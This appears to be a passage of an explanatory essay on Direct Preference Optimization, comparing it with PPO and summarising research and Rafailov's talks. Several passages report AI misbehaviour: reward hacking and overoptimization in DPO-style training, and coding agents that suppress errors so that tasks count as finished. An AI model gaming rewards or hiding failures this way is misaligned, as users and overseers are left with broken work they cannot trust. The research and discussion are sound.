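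Contradictory preferences give DPO's loss a minimum at a finite margin. With a single consistent comparison, the loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so no policy minimizes it. When the same pair is labeled both ways, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. IPO's loss has a finite target margin even without contradictory labels. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a case with three responses in which the comparisons cover only two, and infinitely many policies minimize IPO's loss. Probability can therefore move to responses outside the data in more cases than the study's discussion of contradictory preferences suggests.

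Proposition 1 doesn't show that training will actually reach the bad solutions. To test this, the researchers built a small decision tree with three choices at each step and trained a recurrent network to choose paths through it. They fine-tuned the network on three paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, a substantial share of the probability could end up on a few paths outside the data, while the probability of the paths in the preference pair fell. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes. A single comparison is an extreme case, but the experiment shows that the effect isn't specific to language models.

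The study's appendix offers a second explanation, based on offline reinforcement learning, which Rafailov had worked on earlier. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action taken given the text so far. It shows that a language model's raw scores for possible next tokens can be read as Q-values, the value estimates used in offline reinforcement learning. Under this reading, DPO fits Q-values. But a token's Q-value depends on the values of every token that could come next, including tokens that never follow it in the data. The data doesn't support estimates for those tokens, which is the same problem COMBO addressed in robotics. A small β worsens the problem because the value of a piece of text then depends mostly on the continuation with the highest estimated value. This would explain how an implicit reward can rank the training pairs well while the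 policy writes poor answers, although the study didn't test this directly.

### When falling likelihoods matter

Many researchers noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, even though the method is supposed to teach the model to give preferred responses. Rafailov and his co-authors replied that some decline is expected because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from it. Over samples from the reference model, the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. This average is zero when training starts and becomes negative once the two models differ.

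For instance, suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and training changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%. The log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. Their average over the reference model's samples is −0.22, even if the change was an improvement.

In the experiments on summaries, win rates rose as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell once their likelihood had dropped far enough. A model can therefore improve despite a moderate decline in that likelihood. The argument relies on the preferred responses being close to typical samples from the reference model, and it does not establish which responses gain probability.

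*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), an earlier paper led by Razin, found that probability can move from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. Training a model to refuse unsafe prompts could therefore make it less safe. The failures came from pairs whose two responses were similar in the model's internal representations. The researchers devised a score for this similarity, and removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented these failures.

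Later work suggests a mechanism. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on one pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response. In the same way, lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of a preferred response that resembles it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives conditions under which this happens and shows a run in which the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly before declining, while the rejected response's fell throughout. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that the problem is worse in models that process video, because video is so repetitive.

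A drop in the probability of the preferred response thus doesn't by itself show that training is going wrong. It can happen while a model improves, or because the model is learning the opposite of the intended behavior.

### Changing the loss

To address this, several groups have combined DPO with supervised fine-tuning, adding a term that keeps the probability of good responses high, much as the original SLiC did. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this doesn't guarantee protection from overoptimization unless the set of possible policies is convex, which it isn't for language models.

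Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) is based on the view that the KL penalty is too weak. If a response has become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model, KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 6.9, while the chi-squared penalty uses the full 1,000. χPO therefore heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rarely sampled responses, where the data provide the least information about quality.

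Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties changes one line of the loss. The implicit reward, β log z in DPO, becomes β(z + log z) in χPO, where z is the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). χPO needs the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the reward can no longer be recovered from the policy. Huang and colleagues also cap very large margins.

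If β is 0.1 and the rejected response stays at its reference probability, DPO has to make the preferred response about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model to reach a margin of 1. χPO has to make it only about 9 times as likely.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared against. Existing guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy the model could represent, and covering them all is infeasible for language. If the data cover a good policy well, χPO should therefore find one nearly as good, even if the data cover other policies poorly. They conclude that at least part of the overoptimization problem comes from the algorithm and not from a shortage of information.

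The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and the network can represent the best policy. The error bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

The new loss also doesn't remove the freedom described above. When both responses are much less likely than under the reference model, z is close to zero and χPO's margin is almost the same as DPO's. In the running example, log-probabilities of −24 and −26 give a χPO margin of 0.402, and lowering both by another 10 gives 0.400. The loss is now lower for −19 and −21, where the margin is 0.67, but it does little to prevent further decline once both probabilities are very low.

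*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recommends the chi-squared penalty over KL because of the guarantee. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to preference labels that are noisy or altered to protect privacy. DPO tends to drive both responses' probabilities toward zero, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) addresses this directly by looking for penalties that resist it while keeping the loss easy to compute.

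In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described falling likelihoods as a critical problem for direct alignment. It argues that pairs of similar responses can contain useful information even when a margin-based loss handles them badly. Its proposed method tries small changes to the model's parameters and favors those that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which rules out increasing the margin while both probabilities fall.

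## DPO beside reinforcement learning, in practice and in Rafailov's view

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs even when its loss is changed, while in RLHF the policy generates new responses throughout training. The 2023 experiments suggested that this put DPO at little disadvantage, but Rafailov and colleagues had no strong PPO baseline for dialogue. Other groups built better PPO baselines in 2024.

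### Well-tuned PPO

At the time, DPO led many academic benchmarks even though ChatGPT and Claude had come from RLHF with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that poor tuning of PPO explained much of this discrepancy. They trained a 34-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, with a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. Before this training, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory test problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO lowered that to 18.0%. The researchers then normalized the advantages (estimates of how much better a response did than expected), used larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. With all three changes, PPO reached 44.4%.

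On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. The gap was much wider in safety training, where DPO proved sensitive to its data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. DPO's rate rose to 71.8% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the preference dataset, and to 95.8% when they also removed every pair whose two responses were both safe or both unsafe. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labeled by a reward model, brought it to 99.9%. But the DPO models that scored 95.8% and 99.9% were much less helpful than the PPO model.

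DPO did worst on harder problems from programming contests:

| Training | Contest problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| DPO on recorded programs | 0.0% |
| Repeated DPO on the model's own programs | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

The comparison between PPO and ordinary DPO is uneven, because PPO received test results for its own programs while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. Repeated DPO also used test results but still made the model worse. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on the easier benchmark.

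Xu and colleagues also proved that every policy PPO could find with perfect optimization minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO could not find every policy that does so. Some of the policies that only DPO allows mostly give responses outside the data, as in the three-response example from the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with each method on the same five datasets and averaged its scores across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training.

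| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. Training on UltraFeedback instead of Anthropic's dialogues raised scores by more than 3 points with either method. PPO's clearest advantage was in coding, where it led on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. It scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness.

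PPO also led by an average of 2.3 points on safety, but all of that lead came from the Chatbot Arena data. On the other four datasets, the two methods were about equally safe. Training on Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers who voted there tended to prefer toxic answers.

Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. For a general chat model, the choice between DPO and PPO therefore seems to matter less than the choice of data. The choice of algorithm matters more for code, especially when tests can supply the reward.

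### Responses from the current policy

PPO and DPO differ in both their algorithms and their data, so these comparisons don't show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the data in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. In offline runs, the response pairs came from a fixed dataset. In online runs, the current policy generated both responses, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better one. A larger model stood in for human judgment, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

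Online and offline training both eventually overoptimized on all four datasets. But online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online.

They then saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When the researchers shuffled them, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. The benefit of online training therefore doesn't come only from more varied responses. It also seems to matter that the policy trains on each response while it is still likely to write something similar. Offline training improved with pairs close to what the starting policy would write, but pairs from a strong, fully trained policy didn't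 close the gap with online training.

The offline policies picked the preferred response in the dataset 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies did so slightly less than 50% of the time but wrote better responses. Most of these models had only 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the gap persisted when the researchers made the policy larger.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which Rafailov co-wrote, examines when fresh responses matter. Sampling more often from the current policy clearly helped PPO in a test where the ideal response was as short as possible, which the reference model rarely produced. It made little difference in a test where the ideal response was of average length, which the reference model produced routinely. Fresh responses also helped with a 1.4-billion-parameter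 model trained on more realistic instruction-following data.

These results suggest that DPO is most likely to match reinforcement learning when the reference model already writes good responses fairly often, so training only has to make them more common. DPO also has an advantage over fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, because it pushes down the probability of the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues found that pushing down rejected responses and sampling fresh responses during training each help, and that their benefits are complementary.

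They also classify RLHF as offline reinforcement learning, in the same family as COMBO, because the model that scores the new responses learned only from old data.

### What a reward model adds

It is odd that this works, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and scoring new responses with it adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions, in which optimization is perfect, the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, and the policy can represent the best solution.

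RLHF still had an advantage in their experiments. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The online version had a higher win rate than the offline version, though both used the same human comparisons, starting model and number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

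When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of training examples by adding prompts, the win rate hardly changed. This suggests a problem with one possible explanation, that extra samples make optimization easier even if they are redundant.

They favor the explanation that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all the policies the network can represent. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one of equal size. The sparse-reward task that Shi and colleagues constructed fits this explanation, since its reward is also simple and a separate reward model can take advantage of that.

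In a Hamiltonian cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues, a policy learned to judge answers without learning to write them, which complicates this explanation. Swamy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to the policy having something more complex to learn, but the experiment leaves the cause open. Their account of the search could still be right, though they describe it only as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

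### Where developers use DPO

Developers of open models adopted DPO quickly after Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed in late 2023 that it worked. Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, the DPO paper's three lead authors, described its spread in a 2024 guest lecture for CS234, Stanford's reinforcement learning course. According to Recall's machine-generated summary, *Stanford CS234 I Guest Lecture on DPO* (2024), they said that nine of the top ten models on a Hugging Face leaderboard a few months earlier had used DPO, that Mistral had used it as its only method of preference training, and that Meta had combined it with other methods for Llama 3.

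DPO is still in use, usually as one stage among several. Lambert gives these examples:

| Model | Released | How the developers used DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | On step-by-step reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | On step-by-step reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November 2025 | On partly fresh responses, with a correction for length, before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
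| Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) | December 2025 | Together with another offline loss, on data that a reward model had scored |

The preferences now often come from a strong language model instead of people. Olmo 3's training relied on the finding that the quality gap within a pair matters more than which models wrote the responses. For example, the preferred response can come from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. This seems to conflict with the evidence for fresh responses, but Lambert also recommends including some responses from the model being trained. The two kinds of data may well help in different ways.

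Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. The program might test the policy's code, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, or check the policy's final answer to a math problem against the known one. The policy attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The policy can therefore find solutions that nobody has recorded, whereas DPO needs two finished responses to compare. DPO remains useful for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as tone. Swamy and colleagues note that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 came from reinforcement learning on the models' own responses.

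Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well when a model has learned from the outputs of many different teacher models, as Olmo has, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use more complicated methods that can produce better models. He calls these views hypotheses. The leading closed laboratories don't publish complete training recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether their current models went through a DPO stage, or how much it contributed if they did.

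### Rafailov on DPO and reinforcement learning

In June 2024, Rafailov and Sharma spoke at an event held by the investment firm Scale Venture Partners. The firm's write-up, *New ideas in AI* (Basta, Abram and Kaufmann, 2024), reports that when the two were asked whether there was any reason not to use DPO, they answered "just try DPO first." It adds, in the firm's words rather than theirs, that DPO almost always performs as well as RLHF or nearly so. As advice on where to begin, the remark holds up well for chat models, since Ivison and colleagues found only a small gap and DPO needs much less computation, but it fits the coding results much less well.

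In their CS234 lecture with Mitchell, the two men said that reward hacking, their term for what happens in overoptimization, also affects DPO, IPO and SLiC. I don't recall which of the three was speaking at that point. They suggested that DPO might even be more vulnerable than PPO because it is the stronger optimizer. DPO aims directly at the exact solution to the training objective, while PPO falls short of it, which may protect PPO. They also attributed the problem to limited data, which a different loss doesn't fix.

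The idea that a weaker optimizer is safer is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. It agrees with the 2023 result in which DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. However, when Tang and colleagues used the same loss for online and offline training, offline training still did worse at the same distance from the reference model.

In his October 2025 talk at TED AI San Francisco, Rafailov discussed what reinforcement learning leaves out, using coding agents as an example. These agents often wrap code that might fail in an instruction to ignore any error and carry on. Rafailov compared this to duct tape. He said agents do it because they have limited time and their training rewards only finishing the task, so any effort spent on something more general is wasted.

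This problem is related to reward overoptimization. The reward may measure perfectly whether the task is done, but it leaves out other things the programmer cares about, such as whether the next person can find the bug.

He also complained that agents don't learn from their work. An agent that struggles through a large codebase one day starts from nothing the next, so "every day is their first day of the job." Training on mathematics has a similar flaw, in his view. A model is rewarded for solving a hard problem, then has to rediscover any useful idea for the next one. He proposed giving models something more like a textbook to work through chapter by chapter, and rewarding their progress and ability to learn instead of the number of problems they solve.

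VentureBeat presented the talk as a challenge to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and wrote that Rafailov thought these companies had their strategy backwards. He doesn't name them in any of the remarks it quotes, and what he said about scaling was more moderate. He saw no sign of saturation and thought that the scaling of reinforcement learning had only begun. He predicted that within a year or two the coding agents of 2025 would look as dated as old translation models. He also said that current paradigms would not be enough for artificial general intelligence "under any scale", because models would still lack the ability to learn. But he blamed the data and the training objectives, not the basic design of the models, and he expected general learning algorithms to emerge from large-scale training of the right kind.

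His prediction of rapid progress has held up. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whatever models fail to carry over from one problem to the next, they can still do original mathematics. His larger claim is harder to judge because he gave no test for general intelligence and no date. The companies behind the strongest systems have also disclosed too little about their training to show whether the gains came from scaling the methods of 2025 or from changes like the ones he wanted.
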